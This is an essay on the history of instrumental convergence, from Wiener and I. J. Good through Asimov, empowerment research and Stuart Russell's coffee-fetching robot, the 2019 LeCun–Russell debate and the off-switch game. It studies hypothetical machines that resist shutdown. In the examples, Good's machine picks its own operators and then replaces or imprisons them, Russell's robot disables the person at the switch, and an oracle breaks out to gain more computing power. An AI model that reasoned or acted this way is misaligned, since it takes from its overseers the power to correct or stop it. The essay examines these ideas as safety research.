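Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that machines can produce only what people put into them and so must always remain under human control. His evidence was a checkers program that stored records of its past games, worked out which weighting of factors, such as pieces lost or mobility, went with winning, and used the new weights in later play. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

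Wiener's main worry was speed. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they receive no information about the position of their limbs. People might have the means to stop a machine but not know when to turn it off until it was too late.

Wiener warned that if people cannot intervene in time, they need to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. He told the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom nearly drowns him by fetching water as ordered. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt from unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He thought learning machines might one day direct a nuclear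 war after training on war games. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine could win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener's bottle factory will probably remind a modern reader of Bostrom's paperclips, since both factories have a goal that is harmless in moderation and has no upper limit. But Wiener's factory keeps making bottles only because its owner learns of the problem too late, and it would stop if he ordered it to. For the story to be an instance of instrumental convergence, the factory would have to predict the order, work out that stopping would mean fewer bottles, and take steps to prevent the order.

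Wiener came closer in a passage on slavery. Owners want a slave to be intelligent, so that he is useful, but also subservient, and Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He reasoned that a clever Greek philosopher must often have dominated the less intelligent Roman who owned him. As machines became more capable, he wrote, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw would come nearer. The passage states the conclusion about control, but the comparison leaves the cause unclear, because an enslaved philosopher had wishes of his own before anyone gave him orders. Wiener did not say that the orders themselves would give a machine a reason to dominate its owner.

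*Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong post, also notes the strong overlap between Wiener's passages and the site's discussions of AI risk. The post quotes him on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice, so the overlap lies in the difficulty of specifying a goal, a problem related to instrumental convergence but distinct from it. A badly specified goal makes a machine's resistance to shutdown dangerous, but does not explain why the machine would resist.

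### Good's docile machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, returned to the subject over more than a decade, and his position changed. In a 1959 report quoted by Muehlhauser, he predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

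Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, which is all that the argument's first premise requires. He also raised a form of self-preservation, writing that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" by designing a much better one. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This reluctance depends on selfishness, which a machine may lack, whereas Bostrom's machine would make way for a successor that could be relied on to pursue the same goal. Good also wanted a single such machine under United Nations control, since several might come into conflict, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

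Good's best-known statement comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, often dated 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never have to invent anything after the first one, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo noted that people who quote the sentence usually leave out this condition.

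Good's condition is odd because his plan for controlling the machine depends on the machine's advice, so it works only if the machine is already cooperative. He evidently thought it might not be, but he gave no reason why an ultraintelligent machine would tend either way, and he treated docility as something designers may or may not achieve. In the next lines, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints, he found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. His remark is evidence that the idea circulated mostly in science fiction in the mid-1960s. Good was not mainly giving a warning, since he opened by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early.

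Good's strongest statement came five years later and is much less famous. In a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes at length, Good considered the suggestion that people should stand ready to cut the power if the machine tried to take over. He replied that it was not so simple. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise that they be paid well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots "in order to make sure that it is not switched off". It could have its opponents ridiculed and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

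Good's machine foresees its shutdown and acts over years to prevent it, which no machine in Turing or Wiener does. It protects itself as a means to power, since shutdown would end its bid. But Good took the bid for power as given. He was answering people who already feared a takeover, and he explained how a machine intent on one would defeat the off switch. He concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians, which implies that a machine with a good motive might be safe. Omohundro's chess robot has an innocent motive and still defeats the off switch. To reach Omohundro's argument, Good needed only to extend his reasoning from machines that seek power to machines with other goals, but nothing in the passage suggests that he did.

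### Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest early example of a harmless goal with alarming consequences is attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. In it, someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The machine has too little computing power, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

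This example contains nearly the whole mechanism. The machine's goal concerns a mathematical conjecture and has no connection to power. But the machine sees that a lack of resources lowers its chance of success, and nothing in its objective counts against taking them. The example doesn't mention survival, though a machine that reasons this well would be unlikely to overlook it. It also doesn't include the general claim that almost any goal would lead to the same behavior, but a listener can infer that by changing the conjecture.

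The Riemann hypothesis example is famous, but it is hard to establish that Minsky came up with it. The natural place to look is the essay on minds and programs that he wrote for a 1984 edition of Vinge's science-fiction story *True Names* (1981). The Riemann hypothesis appears in neither the printed essay nor the considerably revised version that Minsky put on the web.

Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, discussed the danger of telling computers what to do without specifying how. He argued that the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more they expose themselves to accidents. He also thought people deceive themselves when they believe that they have clear wishes and merely lack the words for them. The ultimate risk, in his view, would come with goal-achieving programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful, because "the slightest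 accident of careless design" would then be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

Minsky's examples came from fiction. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, robots protect people from themselves, and in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* a computer protects them from an unsuspected enemy. The Mailman has motives of its own. Minsky also named HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which decides that the crew are not up to the mission. HAL is the most interesting of the four because it kills to prevent its disconnection and gives the importance of the mission as its reason. By 1968, then, millions of people had seen a machine defend itself for the sake of its task. Minsky did not develop this point, and attributed the danger to careless design.

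Several pages after the essay's warning about machines, Minsky came close to one of Bostrom's five categories. In a passage explaining human consciousness, he wrote that people value knowledge because it helps them to reach "whichever ends we seek", and that they may first need to gain more and more of it. Knowledge is thus a subgoal that serves any final goal, but Minsky did not connect this passage to his warning.

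The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, has an entry on the Riemann example called *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, in which the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity along the way. The entry says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words, and refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for a fuller discussion. That book came out in 2001, two years before the edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook usually cited for the attribution to Minsky. The earliest traceable printed version is therefore in rationalist writing, and the textbook's phrase "once suggested" suggests that Minsky made the remark in conversation or a lecture.

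If Minsky did make the remark, it is a good candidate for a common source. He was among the best-connected people in AI, and the example appeared in both a rationalist book and a university textbook within two years. The story may also have spread from one of these groups to the other and been attributed to Minsky along the way. Without a dated record of Minsky making the remark, nobody can tell which happened.

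### Asimov's two kinds of self-preservation

Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others.

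In Asimov's robot stories, the designers deliberately build in self-preservation as the Third Law. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Speedy was expensive, so the manufacturer had strengthened his Third Law. Near the pool, the danger rises until the Third Law balances the order, and he runs around the pool in a circle, neither fetching the selenium nor coming back. A robot that wanted to survive only to complete its errands would have no such conflict. It would compare its chance of success if it went on with its chance if it turned back, and then do one or the other. The difference also matters for safety, because an engineer can weaken or delete a built-in law, whereas in Omohundro's argument a machine has a reason to preserve itself whenever it has a task.

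Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is a good forerunner of the argument, though his earlier Third Law is not. In the story, four great computers called the Machines manage the world economy. Small production errors begin to appear, and they cost members of an anti-Machine movement their positions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines must not let humanity come to harm and that their own destruction would harm it more than anything else, so their first care is "to preserve themselves, for us".

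Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" contains every premise of the argument, but not its generality. The Machines have a goal and can foresee an attempt to destroy them. Their destruction would set back that goal, and this loss outweighs the small injuries they do to their opponents. They keep control as a means of serving people. Asimov derived their self-preservation from their devotion to humanity, and nothing in the story suggests that Machines devoted to chess would also protect themselves. Muehlhauser's timeline lists the story as an example of how hard it is to capture human values in rules, and doesn't mention the self-preservation.

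### Empowerment

The general claim about control appeared in research on artificial life, which uses simulated creatures to study how living things behave. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, published two papers, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. A designer of simulated creatures normally has to write a utility function for each task and adjust it by hand. The three researchers wanted one quantity that would be worth having in almost any task, and took their inspiration from the animal kingdom, the social sciences and games.

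They treated the world as a communication channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensations. Let A be a sequence of n actions that the agent could take from its present situation, and S what its sensors register afterwards. The world determines p(s|a), the probability of reading s after actions a. If the agent chooses its actions with probabilities p(a), the mutual information between A and S is

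I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)],

where the sum runs over all actions and readings, and p(s) is the overall probability of reading s. It measures, in bits, how much someone who saw the reading would learn about the actions. Empowerment is the largest value that this can take:

E = max I(A; S), over all possible choices of p(a).

Engineers call this quantity the channel capacity. Because it is a maximum, it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. An agent with many options has high empowerment even when it is idle, and an agent whose actions make no difference has none.

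When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about, because the formula reaches its maximum when all of those readings are equally likely. Suppose a robot on a square grid senses only which cell it is in. It can step north, south, east or west, or stay put, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was.

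| Situation | Cells within reach in one step | Empowerment, one step | Cells within reach in two steps | Empowerment, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a large room | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner of the room | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Locked in a cupboard one cell wide | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. A device with two commands and two possible results has one bit of empowerment if it always works, but only half a bit if each command produces the wrong result 11 per cent of the time.

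A robot that moved to wherever its empowerment was highest would leave the corner of a room for the middle, even if it had no particular destination. It would also avoid the cupboard and, if its model included the possibility, the off switch. This behaviour is sensible for the reason behind instrumental convergence, which is that a robot in the middle can reach more of the places where it might later need to be. The phrase "all else being equal" serves the same purpose as the premise that nothing outweighs the loss of options. The condition fails if, for example, the robot's battery is low and its charger is in the corner.

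Empowerment still differs from Omohundro's argument in two ways. Klyubin and his colleagues proposed it as something designers could build into an agent, which would then pursue control for its own sake, whereas Omohundro predicted that machines would pursue control without anyone building it in. Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. A robot facing a panel of lamps that it could light in any pattern would score highly even if it could affect nothing else, so empowerment is not the same as money, territory or power over people.

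The ideas in the papers come from information theory and artificial life, apparently not from AI-risk writing, and the papers appeared more than two years before Omohundro's. They are the best evidence from before 2008 that researchers outside the rationalist circle could independently conclude that control is useful whatever one's goal. They are not evidence that such researchers would go on to expect a machine to resist its makers.

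### Sorting the texts

| Text | Premises present | Why the machine survives or gains control | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | None | People keep improving machines | Conclusion only |
| Turing, 1951 | None | Machines think better and do not die | Conclusion only |
| Wiener, 1960 | A goal | People react too slowly; clever servants dominate | Resemblance, with the conclusion in the slavery passage |
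| Good, 1965 | A goal, by implication | He leaves it open | Resemblance |
| Good, 1970 | A goal, foresight, loss from shutdown | It already aims to take over | Conclusion, with the mechanism for one goal |
| Riemann example, in print by 2001 | All but foresight of shutdown | It needs resources for a proof | Mechanism, for resources |
| Minsky's afterword, 1984 | A goal | Careless design | Resemblance |
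| Asimov's Third Law, 1942 | Foresight of danger | Designers require it | Resemblance |
| Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", 1950 | All four | Humanity needs the Machines | Mechanism, for one goal |
| Empowerment, 2005 | Loss from lack of control, "all else being equal" | Control helps with most goals | Mechanism, for control |

Sorting these early versions depends on keeping later vocabulary out of earlier texts, which takes some effort. For example, Muehlhauser's timeline entry for Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, about a program that spreads through computer networks, credits the program with "convergent instrumental subgoals" for self-preservation and resource acquisition, and refers the reader to Bostrom's 2012 paper. Ryan's program may well protect itself and gather resources, but a reader can't tell from the label whether Ryan explained this behavior by the program's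 goals or merely gave it animal instincts. The same care applies to Wiener's bottles, which resemble paperclips only to readers who already know the paperclip example.

When a reader doubted that the timeline was worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that it could help in judging how often people come to conclusions about AI risk independently. He thought the ideas had grown and changed gradually as they passed between people. Some of the links are on record, since Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Good cited Turing. But these writers passed on the expectation that machines would take control, while the reason for it, that control would help a machine do whatever its makers had asked, appears in scattered places with no recorded connection between them.

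## Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot

In a June 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose "sole directive" is to fetch coffee. It would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The robot needs no malice or fear of death to behave this way, and Russell thought Hollywood's armies of spontaneously evil machines were silly.

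Three years later, Russell (2019) used the robot in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* to answer Turing's suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments. He argued that the power switch may not be available, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He thought the same was true of a machine told to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi, or given "more or less any definite objective".

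The example meets all four premises of the general argument. The robot's goal is to deliver the coffee. It is intelligent enough to foresee that someone may switch it off on the way. If that happens, it delivers nothing. Nothing outweighs that loss, because the robot cares only about coffee. The word "sole" in the 2016 version made this fourth premise explicit. The premise is easier to miss in the 2019 phrase "definite objective", since a definite objective could include a heavy penalty for touching the switch.

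Russell concluded that Asimov's Third Law is unnecessary and illustrated other instrumental goals with the 2014 film *Transcendence*. In it, a scientist's uploaded mind copies itself onto millions of computers so that nobody can switch it off, then quickly makes a fortune on the stock market to pay for its expansion. Russell noted that the character's final goal seems to be to reunite with his wife, and that a different goal would have led to the same steps.

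Russell applied the argument even to a machine that only answers questions. Some researchers have proposed sealing a superintelligent system behind a firewall and letting it answer only with yes, no or a probability. Russell wrote that if its objective is to answer accurately in a reasonable time, it has an incentive to break out and find more computing power, and to control the people who question it so that they ask only easy questions. He still thought such a machine would be easier to control than a robot that acts in the world, and he advised anyone on the verge of building superintelligence to start with one.

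### The errand as a Markov decision process

Russell gave the example a mathematical form in a 2019 Facebook discussion, which a LessWrong contributor preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent's actions move it between states and earn it reward. The solution is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. In Russell's version, the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some probability of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot will necessarily press the button, "however small" the probability of being switched off is.

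He gave no numbers, but a simple case shows what he meant. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and that the person switches the robot off on one trip in ten. A robot that goes straight for the coffee can expect

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

A robot that disables the person first is certain to deliver the coffee, so its expected reward is 1. Even if the person would interfere on only one trip in a million, disabling them raises the expected reward by one millionth.

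Now suppose disabling the person makes the outcome worth c less to the robot, perhaps because its designers wrote a penalty into its objective. Disabling the person first is then worth 1 − c, so the robot does it only if 1 − c > 0.9, or c < 0.1. If the probability of being switched off is p, the condition is c < p. This is the inequality d × (V − V₀) > c from the general argument, where V, the value of continuing, is one cup and V₀, the value of being off, is zero.

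| Errand | Chance of shutdown per trip | Cost of disabling | Value of leaving the person alone | Value of disabling first | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cup | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | Disable |
| One cup | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Disable |
| One cup | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Leave alone |
| One cup | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 | Disable |
| One cup | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
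| One cup a day for ten days | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.86 | 9.8 | Disable |

Russell's "however small" therefore holds only when disabling the person carries no penalty. He was right about his model, where only coffee affects the reward. But any fixed penalty, however slight, creates a range of small shutdown risks that the robot will accept rather than disable the person.

A preference for early coffee can keep the robot from disabling the person, even if no one included a penalty for doing so. Suppose the robot multiplies the value of a cup by 0.85 for every step it takes. Going straight takes one step and is worth 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. Disabling the person first takes two steps and is worth 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, so the robot leaves the person alone. A more patient robot, with a factor above 0.9, would disable the person first.

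The ten-day errand shows the opposite effect. Every morning, a robot that leaves the person alone risks losing all its remaining deliveries, so it can expect to bring only about 5.9 of the ten cups. It would give up as much as four cups to remove that risk. A machine has more to protect in a longer job, so a penalty that is large enough for one errand may be far too small for a permanent position.

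### The Facebook debate of 2019

The discussion began when Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for years, posted a link to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion piece he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote for Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence doesn't produce this drive any more than horns do. A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that this missed the argument that worried people. He described an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist shutdown and seek power because both would help it make money. Russell then added his toy model, and Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of it.

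LeCun was already annoyed because Vanity Fair had quoted Russell as saying that LeCun's denial of any self-preservation instinct in machines was "simply and mathematically false", and that people had explained this to him in very simple terms. LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well. He gave five reasons why he thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them moronic objectives without safeguards.

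LeCun said that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and you can then turn it off. This is true of the model, but the robot may already have disabled someone on the way, and a robot with a standing order for coffee would keep the instinct until the order ends.

LeCun's next two reasons were his strongest. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguard terms out of the objective, and rather incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. The first reason contradicts the fourth premise. A penalty of 0.2 is enough to protect the person in the one-cup model, as the table shows. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would be deadly, and asked why anyone would build one.

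The right penalty is hard to set. If the person is already reaching for the switch, the chance of shutdown may be 0.9, and a penalty of 0.2 no longer deters the robot. A designer could set the penalty above the value of the whole job, but it would also have to cover every other way of preventing shutdown. In *Human Compatible*, Russell considered a proposal by the logician Moshe Vardi to give the robot the goal of fetching coffee without disabling its off switch. The robot could obey this and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. Russell compared such prohibitions to tax law, which people have been trying for thousands of years to write without loopholes. Zador himself described a loophole during the debate, pointing out that an omnipotent robot would not have to kill anyone because it could put an impenetrable force field around the off switch. Russell replied that a robot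 nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

LeCun thought correcting the objective later would be much easier with machines than with people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, whereas parents and lawmakers can shape human behaviour only from outside. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent on the site as a criterion about two years before the debate. Russell replied that Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one, and that it had put that wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun saw nothing unusual in this, since people had noticed bad effects and corrected them, as societies do with contracts and laws.

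By the end, LeCun had narrowed the disagreement to the risk that someone would inadvertently build a very powerful system with a bad objective that people were "(somehow)" unable to modify. Instrumental convergence suggests why people might be unable to modify it, since a capable system has reason to protect its present goals as well as its survival. Facebook's engineers retrained its ranking software easily, but that software could not foresee being retrained, so their success is little evidence about a system that could foresee it.

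LeCun's last two reasons were that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, which would be vulnerable to attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador similarly expected people to retaliate, or to build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. These points concern the robot's chances of success. In the model, suppose that attacking the person leads with probability r to the robot's destruction before it delivers anything. Attacking is then worth 1 − r, which is better than leaving the person alone only if r is below 0.1, the chance that the person would switch the robot off. Retaliation can therefore deter the robot if the robot expects it to succeed more often than that.

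Russell called the plan for armed robots terrifying. In his summary, Bengio inferred that the defenders would carry weapons and could also have badly chosen values. LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems but not people.

Russell also accused Zador of arguing that two and two don't make four because one of the twos might have been a three. Russell had claimed only that disabling the human was the best policy in the model as he had defined it. Zador compared that policy to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is correct but not the natural answer. He thought killing was a solution that occurs to humans because of their own history, and that it is uncommon in nature. Russell was right about the model, but a proof about a single model can't settle Zador's question of how often the real world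 resembles it.

LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, citing the orangutan, a non-social animal that doesn't seek to dominate. In the model, the subgoal can be as weak as LeCun supposed, but it grows stronger as the task gets longer and more important. LeCun also argued that the first two premises did not yet describe real machines, because essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. He said that engineers trained these systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carried out their tasks with no regard to that objective, so they had no way to deviate.

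Russell's answer concerned what would happen if researchers kept building more capable systems to optimise fixed, known objectives, an approach he called the standard model of AI. When Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share our values, he replied that people do it all the time. He cited software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks, and photo-labelling software that treats all errors as equally bad. LeCun maintained that existential threats have to be explicitly designed as such. Russell replied that nobody had designed fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity, but that they maximise profit and had planned for global warming decades ahead while campaigning to keep burning carbon.

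A researcher who had spent that summer trying to prove theorems about when seeking power is optimal later wrote that he found the whole debate badly confused, though he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. He thought the participants should have specified an environment and a range of objectives the machine might have, then debated how likely it is that seeking power would be the best policy, or that a trained system would learn to seek it. Russell's model shows that the probability is above zero, and LeCun's safeguards, if they work, show that it is below one. The researcher did not think anyone had significantly changed their mind.

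### The off-switch game

In the Scientific American article, Russell proposed three principles for designing machines as a remedy, rather than added penalties. The machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and it should learn about them by observing the choices people make. He claimed that a machine built this way would have a positive incentive to keep its off switch working.

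Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues proved a version of this claim in 2016, in a paper called *The Off-Switch Game*. The game has two players, a human and her robot, whom Russell's book calls Harriet and Robbie. Robbie is considering an action on Harriet's behalf. His only objective is to maximize its value to her, but he doesn't know what that value is. He can go ahead, switch himself off, or explain his plan and let Harriet approve it or switch him off.

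Suppose that Robbie thinks the action is worth +1 to Harriet with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

Switching himself off is worth 0. If he defers to Harriet and she knows her own mind, she will approve the action when it is good and switch him off when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Deferring is better than going ahead by 0.4, which is the expected harm that Harriet's veto prevents. In Russell's own example, Robbie is thinking of booking an expensive hotel whose net value to Harriet is equally likely to be anything between −40 and +60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18.

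For the general proof, let u be the value of the action to Harriet and P(u) Robbie's probability density for it. Going ahead is worth the integral of u × P(u) over all values of u. Deferring is worth the same integral over the positive values only, since Harriet replaces every negative outcome with zero. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better unless Robbie is certain that Harriet wouldn't object. Russell described the theorem as a direct analogue of the well-known result that free information never has negative expected value for a decision-maker.

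The result works by removing the third premise. The coffee robot only loses by being shut down, but Robbie treats Harriet's attempt to switch him off as evidence that his plan was bad, so being off is better by his own measure than carrying on. He has nothing to gain by resisting her, so he needs no penalty for it. Vardi's prohibition leaves the robot with its reason to avoid shutdown and tries to stop it from acting on that reason.

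Several conditions have to hold for this to work, and Russell discussed most of them. Harriet's time may be valuable, and if the loss from asking her is more than 0.4 in the simple example, Robbie will go ahead without asking. Robbie will bother her less often when nearly certain, which is what a busy person would want.

Harriet may also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring to her is worth 0.6 − e, and Robbie will overrule her once e passes 0.4. More generally, if Robbie is sure of his plan with probability q, he defers only when Harriet's error rate is below 1 − q. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will ignore a person who makes mistakes 2 per cent of the time. Russell accepted this in the right circumstances, such as a self-driving car refusing to let a naughty two-year-old switch it off in the middle of a motorway.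 But the same rule gives a very confident machine a reason to disregard almost anyone, so its safety depends on whether its confidence is justified.

A machine that learns about Harriet will grow more confident about her preferences. Russell argued that if Robbie starts by giving some probability, however small, to her true preferences, he will come to know them and will do what she would have done. If he rules them out at the start, he will become sure of something false. Suppose Robbie is certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when she actually values it at 12. The more he watches her, the more firmly he will believe that the value is 25 cents, the closest value he considers possible. He will then behave like a machine with a fixed, wrong objective and will have no reason to let her turn him off.

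Wrongly ruling out one of Harriet's possible preferences hardly matters when the choice is about paperclips, but it would matter a great deal if Robbie were weighing the length of her life against its quality, or acting for the whole human race. Russell's solution was for the robot to rule out no possible preference in advance. He admitted this is hard, because people care about far more things than anyone can list. A robot that manages the climate according to everything scientists usually mention might turn the sky orange, because nobody had listed its colour. Russell knew of no working system that could discover such unlisted preferences, though he thought current ideas in machine learning covered the general approach.

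The theorem also applies only to machines whose purpose is to serve Harriet's preferences. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a machine, and Russell presented it as a reason to abandon the standard model.

### What Russell had read, and when

Well before Omohundro wrote, Russell was asking what would happen if AI succeeded. He got the question from a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young scholar asks a panel of famous literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, came out in 1995 and ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" By Russell's account, the section mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop on "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most people in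 the field had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances.

His worry was therefore his own, but the reason given for it in his textbook came from other people. Minsky's theorem-proving machine was already in the 2003 edition. The third edition, which Russell dates to 2010, cites both Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and a LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, quotes it at length. The book's first chapter cites their 2008 papers on guaranteeing that an AI is friendly. Chapter 26 spends three and a half pages on the possibility that success in AI might end the human race. It reports Omohundro's hypothesis that "even an innocuous chess program" could put society at risk, and gives Minsky's example directly afterward.

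Those pages leave out most of Omohundro's reasoning. The chess program appears under the heading of learning systems that evolve in unintended ways, and the moral is that a program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards. Omohundro's chess robot can become dangerous without changing at all. Minsky's machine seizes resources "to help achieve its goal", so the textbook did explain why a machine might seize resources, but not why a machine with a task to finish would avoid shutdown. It isn't known whether Russell or Norvig wrote the passage, but the book they co-wrote cited Omohundro's paper at least four years before Russell's first known statement of the argument.

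Russell wrote that by 2013 he had become convinced that the issue might be the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried out his ideas on a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He nominated superintelligent AI as the biggest event in the future of humanity, ahead of candidates such as immortality and a visit by aliens, and suggested that it might also be the last. He repeated the line in the article he published with Hawking and Tegmark the following April.

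GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records Russell's interview with the charity evaluator, whose staff were looking into the social effects of AI. Russell was already on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He said that writing down a suitable utility function for a machine would be difficult, that teaching it by rewards might be no better, and that Bostrom's "paperclip argument" applied to both approaches. He also named Bostrom as one of four people GiveWell should talk to. *Superintelligence* didn't appear until that summer, so Russell must have known the argument from Bostrom's earlier work or by word of mouth. GiveWell's staff wrote the notes, so the phrasing may be theirs. The notes contain no claim that a machine would resist shutdown, and they mention the paperclips only to illustrate how hard it is to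 specify what people value.

Russell made the argument about survival in a November 2014 essay for the website Edge. He complained that other contributors were responding to bad arguments, such as those about machines suddenly becoming conscious and evil, and ignoring the "more substantial arguments proposed by Omohundro, Bostrom, and others". He then argued that the utility function may not match human values, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to continue existing and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". The Cambridge centre CSER publicised the essay, including its credit to Omohundro and Bostrom, in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

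Rationalist readers immediately recognized this view. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader found it striking that such a respectable researcher was saying something close to the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and asked whether Russell had dealt with the institute personally. The reader added that even if he had reached the view on his own, the institute deserved credit for getting there first. Others pointed to the textbook's citations of Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Another replied "He has" to the question about personal contact, but gave no date or details. The textbook is better evidence than that reply because anyone can check it, and it predates the essay by about five years.

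In his 2016 article, Russell quoted Wiener's warning about the purpose that people put into a machine, and named neither Omohundro nor Bostrom. Readers who knew his argument only from that article would have thought that he owed it to Wiener, if to anyone. However, he did not attribute the point about survival to Wiener, and introduced it as "another property" of a machine with a purpose. In a note to the coffee passage in *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that the notion of instrumental goals "is due to Stephen Omohundro", and cited *The Basic AI Drives* and an unpublished manuscript. He also discussed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in the book and cited several of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical papers. He thanked Tegmark and the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, for reading drafts, and the Open Philanthropy foundation, a major funder of work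 on AI risk, for supporting his centre at Berkeley.

The coffee robot therefore restates Omohundro's argument. Russell knew of Omohundro's paper before he made the argument, and he used the same premises. He replaced the chess example with coffee, which made it shorter and funnier. He may have already worked out the point himself in the years when he was asking what success would mean, but in the note where he might have mentioned this, he credited Omohundro. The toy decision process makes the premises easier to examine, and it probably took him minutes to construct.

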